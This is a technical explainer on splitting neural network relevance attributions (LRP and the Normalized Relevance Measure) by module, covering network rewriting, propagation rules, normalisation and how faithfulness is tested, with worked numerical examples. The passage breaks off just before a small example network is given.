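# Splitting neural network relevance by module, and testing whether the split is faithful

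## What it means to split relevance by module

Relevance attribution explains one output of a neural network by dividing it among the network's inputs, or among the units inside it. The share each input or unit receives is its relevance. This division is hard to define for a large network all at once, because the parts do different jobs and connect in different ways. Modular decomposition works out the division inside each part separately, then multiplies the results to get a division for the whole network. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, May 2026) set out the general theory, and a second paper (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, June 2026) extended it to modules. Both build on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that dates from 2015.

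### Neurons, layers and shares

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products to a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed function to the total. The result is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights and biases. A common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. The neurons are arranged in layers. The lowest layer holds the input, such as the pixels of an image. Each layer above computes its activations from the layer below, and the top layer holds the output.

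*Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Samek, Arras and colleagues, starts from a linear model, whose output is a sum of weighted inputs. The relevance of an input is its term in that sum, weight times value. The weight alone does not measure relevance, because it is the same for every example, whether or not the feature is present. A deep network, with its ReLUs and extra layers, has no such simple sum. Even in the function x·y, the two inputs matter only jointly, at least near zero, and the image classifier VGG-16 is much more complex, with 138 million weights in 16 layers.

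Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) got round this in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* by splitting the output one neuron at a time. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) sets the output neuron's relevance equal to the prediction and passes it down layer by layer to the input.

Take an invented neuron with two inputs and no bias. One input contributes 3 to its total (activation times weight) and the other contributes 1. The total is 4, so the shares are 3/4 = 0.75 and 1/4 = 0.25. If the neuron holds a relevance of 8, then 6 goes to one lower neuron and 2 to the other. A lower neuron that feeds several upper neurons collects a portion from each, and its relevance is the sum of the portions. In symbols, the portion that goes from upper neuron k to lower neuron i is

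R(i ← k) = R(k) · z(i,k) / Σ z(h,k),

where z(i,k) is the activation of i times the weight from i to k, and the sum runs over every lower neuron h that feeds k. LRP has other propagation rules, which change how z is computed.

The shares of each upper neuron add to one, so the total relevance in every layer equals the prediction, a property called conservation.

Contributions can also be negative. If the 1 in the example were −1, the total would be 2 and the shares would be 1.5 and −0.5, which still add to one. Bach and colleagues interpret a positive score on a pixel as evidence for the presence of what the classifier detects, and a negative score as evidence against it.

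### From shares to walks

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) treats relevance shares, which add to one, as probabilities to map where in a picture a classifier finds a given object. The method starts at an output neuron and picks one "winner" in each layer below. A lower neuron's chance of winning, given the winner above it, is proportional to its activation times its weight. The winners form a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the current position.

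To get true probabilities, Zhang and colleagues excluded every connection with a negative weight. In the neuron with contributions 3 and −1, the shares become 1 and 0, so the evidence against is ignored. As a result, in one of their pictures, which contains both an elephant and a zebra, the map for "elephant" did not suppress the zebra. They fixed this by constructing an artificial "non-elephant" output, with the weights reversed, and subtracting its map.

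Scores for single neurons also leave out how neurons work together. Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, encountered this problem in graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules by repeatedly mixing the features of each node (an atom, say) with those of its neighbours. You can't tell from one atom's score whether the atom matters by itself or because of what it connects to, so they scored walks instead. A walk consists of one node from each layer of a graph network, or one neuron from each layer of an ordinary network.

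*Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that predicts whether a molecule causes mutations. The strong indicator is a nitro group (one nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygen atoms) together with the carbon ring next to it, which agrees with laboratory studies. A method that only scores atoms one by one has to treat each of those atoms as mutagenic on its own.

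Walks are difficult to work with because their number grows exponentially with the depth of the network. Xiong and colleagues observed in the same paper (a preprint followed in May 2026) that the relevance of a walk is a product of shares, so it has the same form as the probability of a route through a Markov chain. Existing fast algorithms for Markov chains can therefore sum relevance over the walks layer by layer, with computation that grows only linearly with depth.

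The Normalized Relevance Measure builds this resemblance into its definition of relevance. It sets the total relevance of all walks to one. The relevance of a neuron, or of any set of neurons in any layers, is the sum of the relevance of the walks that pass through it. Conditional relevance, written R(lower|upper), is the fraction of an upper neuron's relevance that passes to a given lower neuron, which was 0.75 in the opening example. If that upper neuron holds 0.4 of the output's relevance, the portion that runs through both neurons is 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3, just as one multiplies a conditional probability by the probability of the condition. Standard LRP computes one of the many quantities this measure defines, the relevance of the walks that join a given input neuron to a given output.

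The analogy is limited because relevance, unlike probability, can be negative, as Xiong and colleagues state. A share of 1.5 cannot be a probability, and a set of neurons can hold less relevance than one of its members, as the pair with shares 1.5 and −0.5 does. A neuron can also have zero relevance even when walks pass through it, which a probability of zero would rule out. For example, if two walks with relevance 0.3 and −0.3 cross at a neuron that no other walk passes through, the neuron's relevance is zero, although the network may depend heavily on both walks.

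### What a module is, and what it gets

A module is a part of the network that connects to the rest only through its input and output neurons. The June paper applies this idea to the event-based temporal graph network, a model with many parts. Such a network makes predictions from time-stamped interactions. For example, it can predict whether a person is now infected, given who met whom and when. One module updates a stored memory for each person after each batch of meetings, another refines the memories into a final description, and a third turns that description into a prediction. According to Xiong and colleagues, earlier explanation methods for these networks mainly covered the two later modules. That is a serious omission if the infection arrived through a chain of meetings, because the memory is where the record of that chain builds up.

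Splitting by module lets a builder define the relevance shares inside each module without considering the others. Each module then has a module factor, the matrix of conditional relevances of its input neurons given its output neurons, and multiplying these factors gives the relevance for the whole network. This is especially convenient when modules repeat. A recurrent network that applies the same cell at every time step needs one set of rules, reused with each step's activations.

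Each module's factor describes how much of the relevance at the module's outputs goes to each of its inputs. It is not a score for the module itself, as if the memory were worth 60 per cent of the prediction and the decoder 40. Such scores make no sense for modules that follow one another, because conservation puts all of the relevance through every one of them, so each would score 100 per cent.

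### Adding up, multiplying, describing

Three questions about such a decomposition are easily confused: whether the shares add up, whether the factors multiply, and whether the result describes the model. A builder can guarantee that the shares add up and the factors multiply without learning much about the model.

Dividing each neuron's contributions by their sum gives shares that add up to one, as long as the sum is not zero. But Bach and colleagues warned in 2015 that a decomposition that conserves relevance is neither unique nor necessarily meaningful. Their counterexample can be shown with the numbers used above, where contributions of 3 and −1 give an output of 2. One rule assigns each input its own contribution, 3 and −1. Another divides the output in proportion to the sizes of the contributions, ignoring their signs, and assigns 1.5 and 0.5. Both pairs total 2, but the second rule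 makes both inputs appear to support the prediction, when one of them counted against it.

*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same point more generally. It proves that, for the class of networks it covers, every admissible way of sending relevance down conserves the output, so conservation cannot determine which one to use. *Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation* (2026) points out that conservation also doesn't determine how to split relevance where a network multiplies two signals together. Giving all the relevance to one signal or half to each would conserve the total.

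Multiplying the shares assumes the backward Markov property, which means that a lower neuron's share depends only on the neuron directly above it in the walk, and not on how the relevance got there. Suppose the 0.75 in the example became 0.6 whenever the relevance had come down by a different route. The shares could still add to one for each route, but no single table of shares would reproduce the walks. The Normalized Relevance Measure avoids this by building the property into the definition of a walk's relevance, which makes the product exact for any table, even one of random numbers. Xiong and colleagues noted in 2022 that their algorithms work for any propagation matrices and any definition of relevance, including tables with negative entries and tables that do not add to one.

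Shares can add up correctly and still misdescribe the model. In the earlier example of a neuron with contributions 3 and 1, swapping the shares would give 0.25 to the input contributing 3 and 0.75 to the input contributing 1. These shares still sum to 1 and can still be multiplied with any shares above or below them, but they are wrong, because removing the input with the smaller share takes away three quarters of the neuron's total. Finding the error requires looking at what the neuron computes, not just at the arithmetic of the shares.

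Part of the confusion comes from the literature. Samek and colleagues list conservation among the measurable aspects of an explanation that relate to faithfulness. Conservation is a reasonable property to want in an explanation, but it doesn't test faithfulness. In practice, researchers tend to keep the two separate. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) uses LRP as its main tool for attributing a model's output to genes and mentions conservation when describing LRP, but its evidence for faithfulness comes from masking highly ranked genes. Xiong and colleagues likewise support their claim that the Normalized Relevance Measure is faithful with experiments that remove neurons, which is the right kind of evidence.

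### Faithful and plausible

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. The usual reference, Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), contrasts it with plausibility, the degree to which an explanation convinces a human reader. An explanation can have one without any of the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would perform better with these highlights because sensible-looking ones reliably indicate a correct answer, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached that answer. They also imagine a judge who reads a convincing but false explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and suggest that this may be the worst case.

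They advise keeping human judgement out of tests of faithfulness, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation was right would already understand the model. This advice is especially relevant to relevance methods, whose results are often pictures. When Xiong and colleagues applied the Normalized Relevance Measure to VGG-16, the strongest interaction between two layers fell on a bird's head in one photograph and on whales' fins in another. A person would look in the same places, which makes the explanation plausible. But if the propagation rule was a bad one, the method could have produced the same picture for a network that relied on the water around the whales.

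Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is simpler than the model, so a critic can always find somewhere the explanation is wrong. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers a definition for measuring how faithful relevance scores are. First, the scores must predict the observed effects of a stated family of interventions, such as masking words, to within a stated tolerance. Second, the model must have seen that kind of intervention in training. Otherwise, the change in output may reflect how the model handles unfamiliar input rather than the importance of what was removed.

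*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that three accepted measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, can be illustrated with an invented classifier of film reviews. The word "superb" or the word "wonderful" raises its score by 0.6, but both together raise it no further, and "recommend" adds 0.3. A review with all three words scores 0.9. Suppose one explanation names "superb" and another names "recommend". Sufficiency is the drop in score when only the named word remains, and a smaller drop is better. The drop is 0.3 for "superb" and 0.6 for "recommend". Comprehensiveness is the drop when the named word is removed, and a larger drop is better. The drop is 0 for "superb", because "wonderful" still adds the same 0.6,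 and 0.3 for "recommend". The explanation naming "superb" therefore ranks higher on sufficiency and the one naming "recommend" ranks higher on comprehensiveness, though neither measure is wrong.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a real but incompletely specified requirement, and that anyone testing for it has to justify their choice of comparison by what the explanation will be used for. They analyze tests that change the input but not the model. Splitting relevance by module also involves claims about intermediate neurons and the routes between them. Changing the input usually disturbs many routes at once, so checking those claims requires intervening on the neurons themselves.

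## Rewriting the network as layers and choosing the modules

Relevance can pass down layer by layer only if every connection in the network runs from one layer to the next. The image classifier VGG-16 has this form, but many networks don't. A recurrent network feeds its state back into itself, some networks have skip connections that jump over layers, and others take input or produce output at intermediate layers. Xiong and colleagues therefore rewrite such a network as a "proper" feed-forward network before they define relevance. They divide it into modules after rewriting it.

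### Source and drain neurons

Relevance passes from the network's output to its input. A source neuron sends relevance without receiving any, and a drain neuron receives relevance without sending any on. A proper network has no skip connections, and it has source neurons only in its output layer and drain neurons only in its input layer.

The restriction exists because every layer must hold the same total relevance, which the Normalized Relevance Measure sets to one. A drain in an intermediate layer removes relevance and a source adds it, so either would change the total in the layers below. Scores in different layers would then be fractions of different totals and would not be comparable. Xiong and colleagues prove that intermediate layers have no drains or sources if the raw contributions to each upper neuron have a positive sum. Dividing the contributions by that sum makes every neuron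 pass on exactly the relevance it received.

Whether a network is proper depends on how it passes relevance as well as on its wiring. The bias is the usual example, because it acts like an extra neuron with no inputs, and any relevance it received would stop there. Xiong and colleagues allow a builder to ignore the bias by sending no relevance to or from it. Suppose a neuron's two inputs contribute 3 and 1 and its bias contributes 4, for a total of 8. If the bias counts, the inputs receive 3/8 and 1/8 of the relevance, and the bias receives the other half. If the bias is ignored, the inputs receive 3/4 and 1/4. The layer totals are then correct, but the shares no longer show that half of the neuron's total came from a constant.

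### Unfolding, copying and moving

The conversion has a rule for each obstacle:

- For recurrence, the builder unfolds the network, writing out each time step as a layer of its own.
- For a skip connection, the builder copies the neurons at its lower end into every layer that it jumps over.
- For an output partway up, the builder copies the output neurons upward to the top layer.
- For an input partway up, the builder moves the input neurons to the bottom layer and copies them upward to the layer that uses them.

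One of the networks in the May paper takes in three numbers at each of 100 time steps and keeps a hidden state of 16 numbers. When the network is unfolded, its inputs enter at 100 different depths. The conversion moves them all to the bottom, so each layer holds the current hidden state plus copies of every input not yet used. The bottom layer has 16 + 300 = 316 neurons, the layer after 50 steps has 16 + 150 = 166, and the layer after the last step has only the 16 hidden-state neurons. The conversion adds 14,850 copies in total to a network with 300 input neurons.

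The conversion does not change what the network computes. Each copy has a single incoming connection with weight 1 and no bias or ReLU (which would turn a negative value into zero), so every original neuron receives the same numbers as before. Xiong and colleagues call the conversion virtual for this reason. The model runs in its original code, and the copies exist only in the propagation matrices, the tables of raw contributions used to calculate the shares. In these matrices, each copy passes all its relevance to the neuron it duplicates.

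### A residual block with its copied branch

The residual block, the repeating unit of ResNet image classifiers, shows why skip connections need this treatment. Its main branch transforms the input, and a skip connection adds the original input to the result. In a made-up example, the bottom layer has neurons a = 2 and b = 1, the middle layer has m = ReLU(a + b) = 3, and the output is y = m + a = 5.

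The relevance at y splits into 3/5 = 0.6 for m and 2/5 = 0.4 for a. But a lies two layers down, so the middle layer holds only 0.6. The conversion places a copy of a, written a′, beside m, which brings the middle layer's total to 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. Then m divides its 0.6 in the ratio 2 to 1, passing 0.4 to a and 0.2 to b, and a′ passes its whole 0.4 to a. This gives a 0.8 and b 0.2, which is correct because y equals 2a + b for these values, and a supplies 4 of the 5. The walks from y through m to a and from y through a′ to a each carry 0.4 and remain separate.

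Without the copy, we need a rule for dividing the relevance where the branches meet. Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024) note in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* that the original LRP rule covers two consecutive layers and so leaves this open. They considered an equal split, which in the invented block would give *a* a relevance of about 0.83, but adopted a split in proportion to the absolute values of the two branches' outputs. That gives 0.6 and 0.4 here, the same as the copied branch, but the two approaches disagree when the outputs have opposite signs. For outputs of 3 and −1, their rule would assign 0.75 and 0.25, while ordinary shares are 1.5 and −0.5.

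Copying also ensures that the contributions of both branches are divided by the same sum. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) reports artifacts in the input scores when the two branches are computed separately and added without first being normalised, because the results can differ in magnitude.

### Modules in series and in parallel

Once the network is written as layers, a module can be defined exactly as some neurons from each of several consecutive layers. The neurons in the lowest layer are its inputs, those in the highest are its outputs, and those in between have no connections outside the module. Xiong and colleagues allow neighbouring modules to share input and output neurons.

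Two modules are in series when the outputs of the lower one are the inputs of the upper one, and every walk passes through both. Two modules are in parallel when they lie between the same two layers and each walk passes through one or the other. Parallel modules must not overlap, but they often share inputs. For example, the main branch and the skip connection in the residual block both start from a.

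A duplication layer separates them by giving the main branch its own copies of a and b, and the skip connection another copy of a. The block then consists of a duplication layer, two parallel modules and a final module that adds their outputs. When relevance is propagated back through the block, the main branch's copies of a and b receive 0.4 and 0.2, and the skip connection's copy of a receives 0.4. The duplication layer adds each copy's relevance to the original, so a again gets 0.8. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses the same sum for ResNets, adding the relevance that reaches a block's input through the main path to the relevance that reaches it through the shortcut.

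Parallel modules don't need the same number of layers. The main branch has a total relevance of 0.6 at every layer and the skip connection has 0.4, so they add up to one whichever layer you pick from each. Xiong and colleagues therefore number each module's layers separately, starting from zero, and show only the module's inputs and outputs at the top level.

### The temporal graph network

*Temporal Graph Networks for Deep Learning on Dynamic Graphs* (Rossi, Chamberlain and colleagues, 2020) introduced the temporal graph network. It stores a memory for each person as a list of numbers. When two people meet, a message function combines their memories with the features of the meeting and the time since the last update. An aggregator merges the messages for anyone who had several meetings in the same batch, and an updater computes the new memory from the merged message and the old memory. A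 memory goes stale if the person meets nobody for a long time, so an embedding step can refresh it with information from the person's neighbours.

Xiong and colleagues connect three top-level modules in series: event processing, embedding, and decoding. The event processing module contains several levels of smaller modules. The table shows the hierarchy for batches of one event, the case they work out in full.

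| Module | Inputs | Outputs | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event processing | Initial memories, event features | Final memories, copies of the event features | One batch module per batch, in series |
| Batch | Memories before the event, event features | Memories after the event, copies of the event features | A duplication layer, then memory update in parallel with plain copying |
| Memory update | Old memories of the two people, features of their meeting | New memories of the two people | A duplication layer, then message and aggregation in parallel with a copy of the old memories, then the update |
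| Embedding | Final memories, event features | A final description of each person | Attention layers, or a plain copy of the memories |
| Decoding | Final descriptions | The prediction | Ordinary layers |

Much of this structure just copies values. A meeting changes two memories, so in a simulated epidemic among 500 people, the other 498 memories pass through each batch module unchanged. Inside the memory update, the old memory reaches the updater twice, once directly and once as part of the message, so that module needs its own duplication layer. An LSTM cell, a recurrent unit with its own internal memory, can be split the same way, with one module per time step.

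The layers have to follow the order of computation, which isn't always the order of events. Suppose Ann meets Ben, and Ben then meets Cara, all in one batch. The message to Cara uses Ben's memory from before the batch, so nothing about Ann reaches Cara's memory through these two meetings. Giving each meeting its own layer would create a walk from Ann to Cara that the model doesn't have. Linked meetings can easily fall in the same batch in practice, since Rossi and colleagues settled on batches of 200 interactions. During training, they also delay each memory update, storing the raw material for a person's latest message until that person next appears in a batch.

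### Hidden connections

The event-processing module outputs copies of the event features along with the memories, because the embedding function that Rossi and colleagues define also takes the features of a person's past interactions directly. *Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks via Memory Backtracking* (2026) describes the embedding step in the same way. Without these copies, a diagram that runs from events to memories to embeddings would omit this connection, and the module would not separate the events from the rest of the network.

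The copies must carry the values that the later module uses. Xiong and colleagues define an event's features to include the time between the event and the moment the features are used. The embedding module uses the features later than the message function does, so this elapsed time can differ between the two.

Copying the features captures only part of an event's effect. A meeting also makes two people neighbours, and so determines whose memories the embedding module combines. No neuron represents that link, so it receives no relevance. The relevance that flows through it to a neighbour's memory goes to whatever built that memory.

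Checking the layer totals may not reveal a missing connection. Suppose someone overlooks the skip connection in the invented residual block and treats m as the only input to y. Then m receives a share of 1, and a and b receive 2/3 and 1/3. These scores are wrong, even though they still add up to one in every layer.

The builder does find the error by holding the module's declared inputs fixed, changing something else below the module, and checking whether the module's output changes. With m held at 3, raising a from 2 to 4 raises y from 5 to 7, so a must reach y by a route that bypasses m. A connection can also leave from the middle of a module without passing through its outputs. To find one, the builder changes an internal neuron while holding the module's outputs fixed, and checks whether the final prediction changes. A null result on one example is weak evidence, because a closed gate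 or an inactive ReLU can block the connection for that input. The builder should therefore repeat the test on several examples.

It also helps to list every value that the module's code uses. Each should be a declared input, a weight or a constant. Modules may share weights, as the repeated batch modules do, since weights carry no information from one part of the input to another.

### Coarse and fine cuts

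A coarse split, such as event processing, embedding and decoding, is easy to describe and has few boundaries to check, but it hides the neurons inside each module. Xiong and colleagues score an event partly by the relevance that passes through the messages it produced. Those messages are internal to the event processing module, so a split into only these three modules would have no layer in which to measure that relevance.

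Dividing the network finely produces simple parts, such as a weighted sum, a gate or a copy, each with a known rule for passing relevance. But it also requires more copying and creates more boundaries where a hidden connection can go unnoticed.

Modules can contain smaller modules, so a builder can define relevance for the small ones and report it for the large ones. Regrouping the same small parts into different modules leaves the relevance of every walk unchanged. The choice of modules affects the result only if someone sets a large module's shares directly, with a rule that isn't derived from its parts.

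### Modules of the architecture and modules of function

A module needs only the right connections to be valid. It doesn't have to perform a distinct job, even if its name suggests one. The survey *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023) describes work in which training modules together end to end was not enough to make them specialise well.

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested how far wiring determines function. They built a network from two halves of 100 neurons each and gave each half its own handwritten digit as input. The network had to return one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other digit if not. Each half could therefore have specialised in its own digit and passed the other half only whether that digit was odd or even.

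Béna and Goodman varied the number of connections between the halves and measured separation with a score that runs from 0, when every neuron connects to every other, to 0.5, when the halves are disconnected. At 0.35, where by their formula about 18 per cent of the possible cross-connections exist, the halves showed little or no specialisation. On two of their three measures, specialisation began to rise only above 0.49, where fewer than 1 per cent exist. The modules of a temporal graph network exchange far more than a few numbers, so there is little reason to assume that "memory" and "embedding" perform the separate functions their names suggest.

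Conversely, a network can have separate functions that no grouping of neurons would isolate. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) studied recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. For two unrelated tasks, they looked for one part whose removal damaged only the first task and another whose removal damaged only the second. In a network with the smooth activation function tanh, groups of neurons chosen for their selectivity scored 0.00 on this test. The score rose to 0.37 when they instead removed combinations of neurons, found by rotating the axes used to describe the activations, and to 0.47 with more general linear maps.

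Modules can contain linear combinations of neurons if we add two virtual layers, one that applies the linear map and one that reverses it. The forward computation stays the same, and each combination becomes a neuron that a module can contain. Under the basic LRP rule, the two maps also cancel in the backward pass, provided that no total is zero, so each neuron below the added layers keeps the same relevance. Under rules that give extra weight to positive connections, the maps generally don't cancel, so the added layers can change the explanation even though the model is the same.

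## Normalising the relevance passed from one layer to the next

Once the network is in layers, each pair of neighbouring layers needs a table showing what fraction of every upper neuron's relevance goes to every lower neuron. An LRP rule provides raw contributions, and normalising turns them into fractions that add to one. This changes nothing for the many rules whose fractions already add to one. For rules that lose or create relevance, it can change the explanation a great deal, and the result depends on where the builder puts the small constant that prevents division by zero and how they treat the bias.

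### From raw contributions to shares

Xiong and colleagues begin with the propagation matrix, which has a row for each neuron in the lower layer and a column for each neuron in the upper layer. They divide each entry by the sum of its column, a step called column normalisation, to get the conditional relevances. When the entries are activations times weights, this is the same division as in the basic LRP formula, but the entries can also come from other rules.

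The same normalisation applies to the output layer, so two outputs with scores of 3 and 1 start with relevances of 0.75 and 0.25. Scores of 3 and −2.9 would give awkward values of 30 and −29, so a builder who wants to explain one output can instead give it a relevance of one and the others zero. This also avoids starting from a negative score. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) warn in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* that under some rules a negative output score can reverse the sign of all the relevance below it.

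Some layers hold several kinds of neuron. A recurrent layer, for example, combines the previous hidden state with a new input. The builder can fill in a separate block of the matrix for each combination of kinds, and can use different rules for different blocks, but must normalise each column across all its blocks together. If the hidden state contributes 9 to a neuron and the new input contributes 1, joint normalisation gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Normalising each block separately and averaging would give them half each, however little the input contributed. Xiong and colleagues also allow a weight on each block before normalising. This weight is usually 1 where contributions are added, but other values are useful at gates.

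Normalisation requires every column of raw entries, and the raw output relevance, to have a sum greater than zero (the positive-sum condition). A sum of zero would mean dividing by zero. A negative sum reverses the sign of every share, which is easy to miss because the shares still add to one. For example, a neuron with contributions of 1 and −3 and a bias of 5 has a total of 3, so it is active, and the second input lowers its activation. If the builder leaves out the bias, the contributions sum to −2 and the shares are −0.5 and 1.5. The second input then gets credit for raising the activation it lowered, while the layer totals still look normal.

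This can't happen to an active ReLU neuron without a bias, because its contributions must have a positive sum for it to be active. So the columns to check are those of active neurons with large positive biases. Where the condition fails, a rule that strengthens positive contributions or drops negative ones can restore it.

### What the columns of each rule add up to

The common rules differ in how they fill the matrix. LRP-0 divides each contribution by the neuron's total. The epsilon rule does the same after moving the total away from zero by a small constant ε. The gamma rule multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ. The alpha-beta rule normalises the positive and negative contributions separately, then gives the positive group a total share of α and the negative group −β. The z-plus rule is the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0, so it keeps only positive contributions. Zhang and colleagues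 developed it independently as Excitation Backprop. The flat rule ignores the contributions and gives every input the same share.

The table applies each rule to a neuron with contributions of 3 and −1, no bias and positive activations below it.

| Rule | What a column sums to | Shares for 3 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 1 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.1 | Less than 1, by an amount that varies between neurons | 1.43 and −0.48 |
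| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | 1 | 1.36 and −0.36 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | α − β = 1 | 2 and −1 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1.5, β = 0 | α − β = 1.5 | 1.5 and 0 |
| Z-plus | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Flat | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Bach and colleagues, who introduced the alpha-beta rule, put a plus sign in front of β and required α + β = 1. Xiong and colleagues put a minus sign there, so the requirement becomes α − β = 1. Copying a value of β from one formula into the other gives the wrong column sum. Even with the correct values, the requirement guarantees a column sum of 1 only for neurons with both positive and negative contributions. With α = 2 and β = 1 in the minus-sign formula, a neuron whose contributions are all positive has a column sum of 2 unless the software handles this case separately.

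LRP-0, gamma, z-plus and flat all have columns that sum to one, but whether the second input counted against the neuron, had no effect or helped depends on the rule. In practice, people mix rules. Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe a common mixture for image classifiers, with epsilon or LRP-0 in the layers near the output, alpha-beta in the convolutional layers and flat at the input. Using LRP-0 throughout a deep network gave noisy heatmaps, and using alpha-beta throughout highlighted much the same regions regardless of the class being explained. The mixture was better at locating the object and distinguishing classes. Xiong and colleagues used a similar mixture for VGG-16, with z-plus in the convolutional layers.

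### When normalising changes only the scale

Schnake and colleagues originally defined the relevance of a walk as the product of the matrix entries along it, times the relevance of the output, without normalisation. Xiong and colleagues prove that their own definition gives the same answer, up to an overall scale, if all the columns in a layer have the same positive sum. This constant-sum condition allows the sum to differ between layers.

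Every walk goes through exactly one column in each layer, so normalising divides every walk's relevance by the same number. With α = 1.5 and β = 0, a network with three sets of connections multiplies each walk's relevance by 1.5³ = 3.375. Dividing by 3.375 leaves the ranking of walks, neurons and inputs unchanged.

The epsilon rule breaks the condition because its column sums vary within a layer. Suppose an output gives half its relevance to neuron p and half to neuron q. The column for p sums to 1, but the column for q sums to 0.5, so q passes on only half of its relevance. Under the older definition, the walks through p total 0.5 and those through q total 0.25. Scaling these to total 1 gives p two thirds of the relevance and q one third. Column normalisation instead rescales q's column to sum to 1, so p and q each keep the half that the output gave them.

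The overall rescaling makes a neuron's share depend on what happens in lower layers. In the example, p's share of the output rose from one half to two thirds only because q lost relevance in a lower layer. Xiong and colleagues reject the rescaling for a slightly different reason, that it breaks the backward Markov property. But the factors from higher layers cancel, so the only thing above a neuron that affects its share is still the neuron directly above it.

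This is a serious defect when working with modules, because changing the rule in a lower module would change the factor of the module above it, and nobody could define the modules separately. Column normalisation keeps each table of shares independent of the layers below.

### Contributions that nearly cancel

Suppose a neuron's two inputs contribute 1 and −0.999, for a total of 0.001. LRP-0 assigns them shares of 1,000 and −999. These add to one but are extremely unstable. If the first contribution rises to 1.001, the shares become 500.5 and −499.5. The effect is often smaller than these numbers suggest, because in a ReLU network that uses LRP-0 throughout, a neuron with such a small activation usually receives little relevance from above. Most software still uses a stabiliser, the constant ε, to reduce the instability.

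Adding ε = 0.1 to the denominator changes the total to 0.101 and the shares to 9.90 and −9.89. These sum to about 0.01, so the neuron loses 99 per cent of its relevance. *Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation* gives the exact fraction lost as ε / (|s| + ε), where s is the neuron's total. A neuron with a total of 2 would lose under 5 per cent. A neuron's relevance can be negative, so moving it towards zero can raise the layer total as well as lower it. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) describes the stabiliser as absorbing or generating varying amounts of relevance.

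The sign of ε matters too. Bach and colleagues add ε when the total is positive and subtract it when the total is negative, which always moves the denominator away from zero. Some formulas always add it, including the one in *LRP Rule Overview*, the documentation of a Julia-XAI software package. With ε = 0.1, a total of −0.2 would become −0.1, and the neuron would pass on twice the relevance it received. The package's default ε is one millionth, so this is very unlikely to matter.

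Some researchers want relevance to be lost between layers. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) notes that the stabiliser ε absorbs relevance where contributions are weak or contradictory, and that a large ε tends to keep only the most salient factors. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses ε = 0.1 at every layer and describes the result as a smoother redistribution. This is reasonable if the purpose is a readable map of the inputs, but it means that scores in different layers are no longer comparable.

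Normalising the columns of the epsilon rule removes its damping and turns it back into LRP-0. The constant in the denominator scales every entry in a column equally, so it cancels when the entries are divided by their sum. Dividing 9.90 and −9.89 by their sum gives 1,000 and −999 again, the same values as without the stabiliser.

Xiong and colleagues therefore add ε to each raw entry before normalising. With ε = 0.1, the entries become 1.1 and −0.899, their sum is 0.201, and the shares are 5.47 and −4.47. These shares still add to one but are much smaller in magnitude than 1,000 and −999.

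This version has costs of its own:

- An input that contributed nothing gets a share. Adding a third input with a contribution of 0 to the example gives shares of 3.65, −2.99 and 0.33, so the idle input receives a third of the neuron's relevance.
- The effect grows with the width of the layer. With 1,000 inputs, an ε of 0.001 adds 1 to the column sum, which may be as large as the neuron's real total.
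- It can cause the problem it is meant to prevent. Contributions of 1 and −1.199 sum to −0.199, and adding 0.1 to each brings the sum to 0.001. In a ReLU network that neuron is inactive and would get no relevance under LRP-0, but the constants added in the layer above give it some.

An ε of 0.1 exaggerates all of these, and Xiong and colleagues set ε to zero in their test on a small image classifier. Any nonzero ε should be added only where a connection exists, because adding it elsewhere would create walks that the model doesn't have. In their matrices for a recurrent network, Xiong and colleagues leave the entries between unconnected neurons at zero.

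Two other approaches avoid the constant. The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 gives 2 and −1 however closely the contributions cancel, and Bach and colleagues proposed it partly for this reason. Dividing in proportion to absolute values gives almost exactly 0.5 and 0.5. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, suggest this second rule for additions in a system that propagates relevance through each elementary operation of a model. This rule conserves relevance and can't produce large shares, but it hides the fact that the two contributions had opposite signs.

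### What to do with the bias

If the denominator includes the bias, the inputs' shares no longer add to one. Bach and colleagues show that the bias then absorbs or injects relevance, depending on its sign, and Samek and colleagues write conservation as an approximate equality for the same reason.

A small network invented for the purpose shows how much this choice can matter. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

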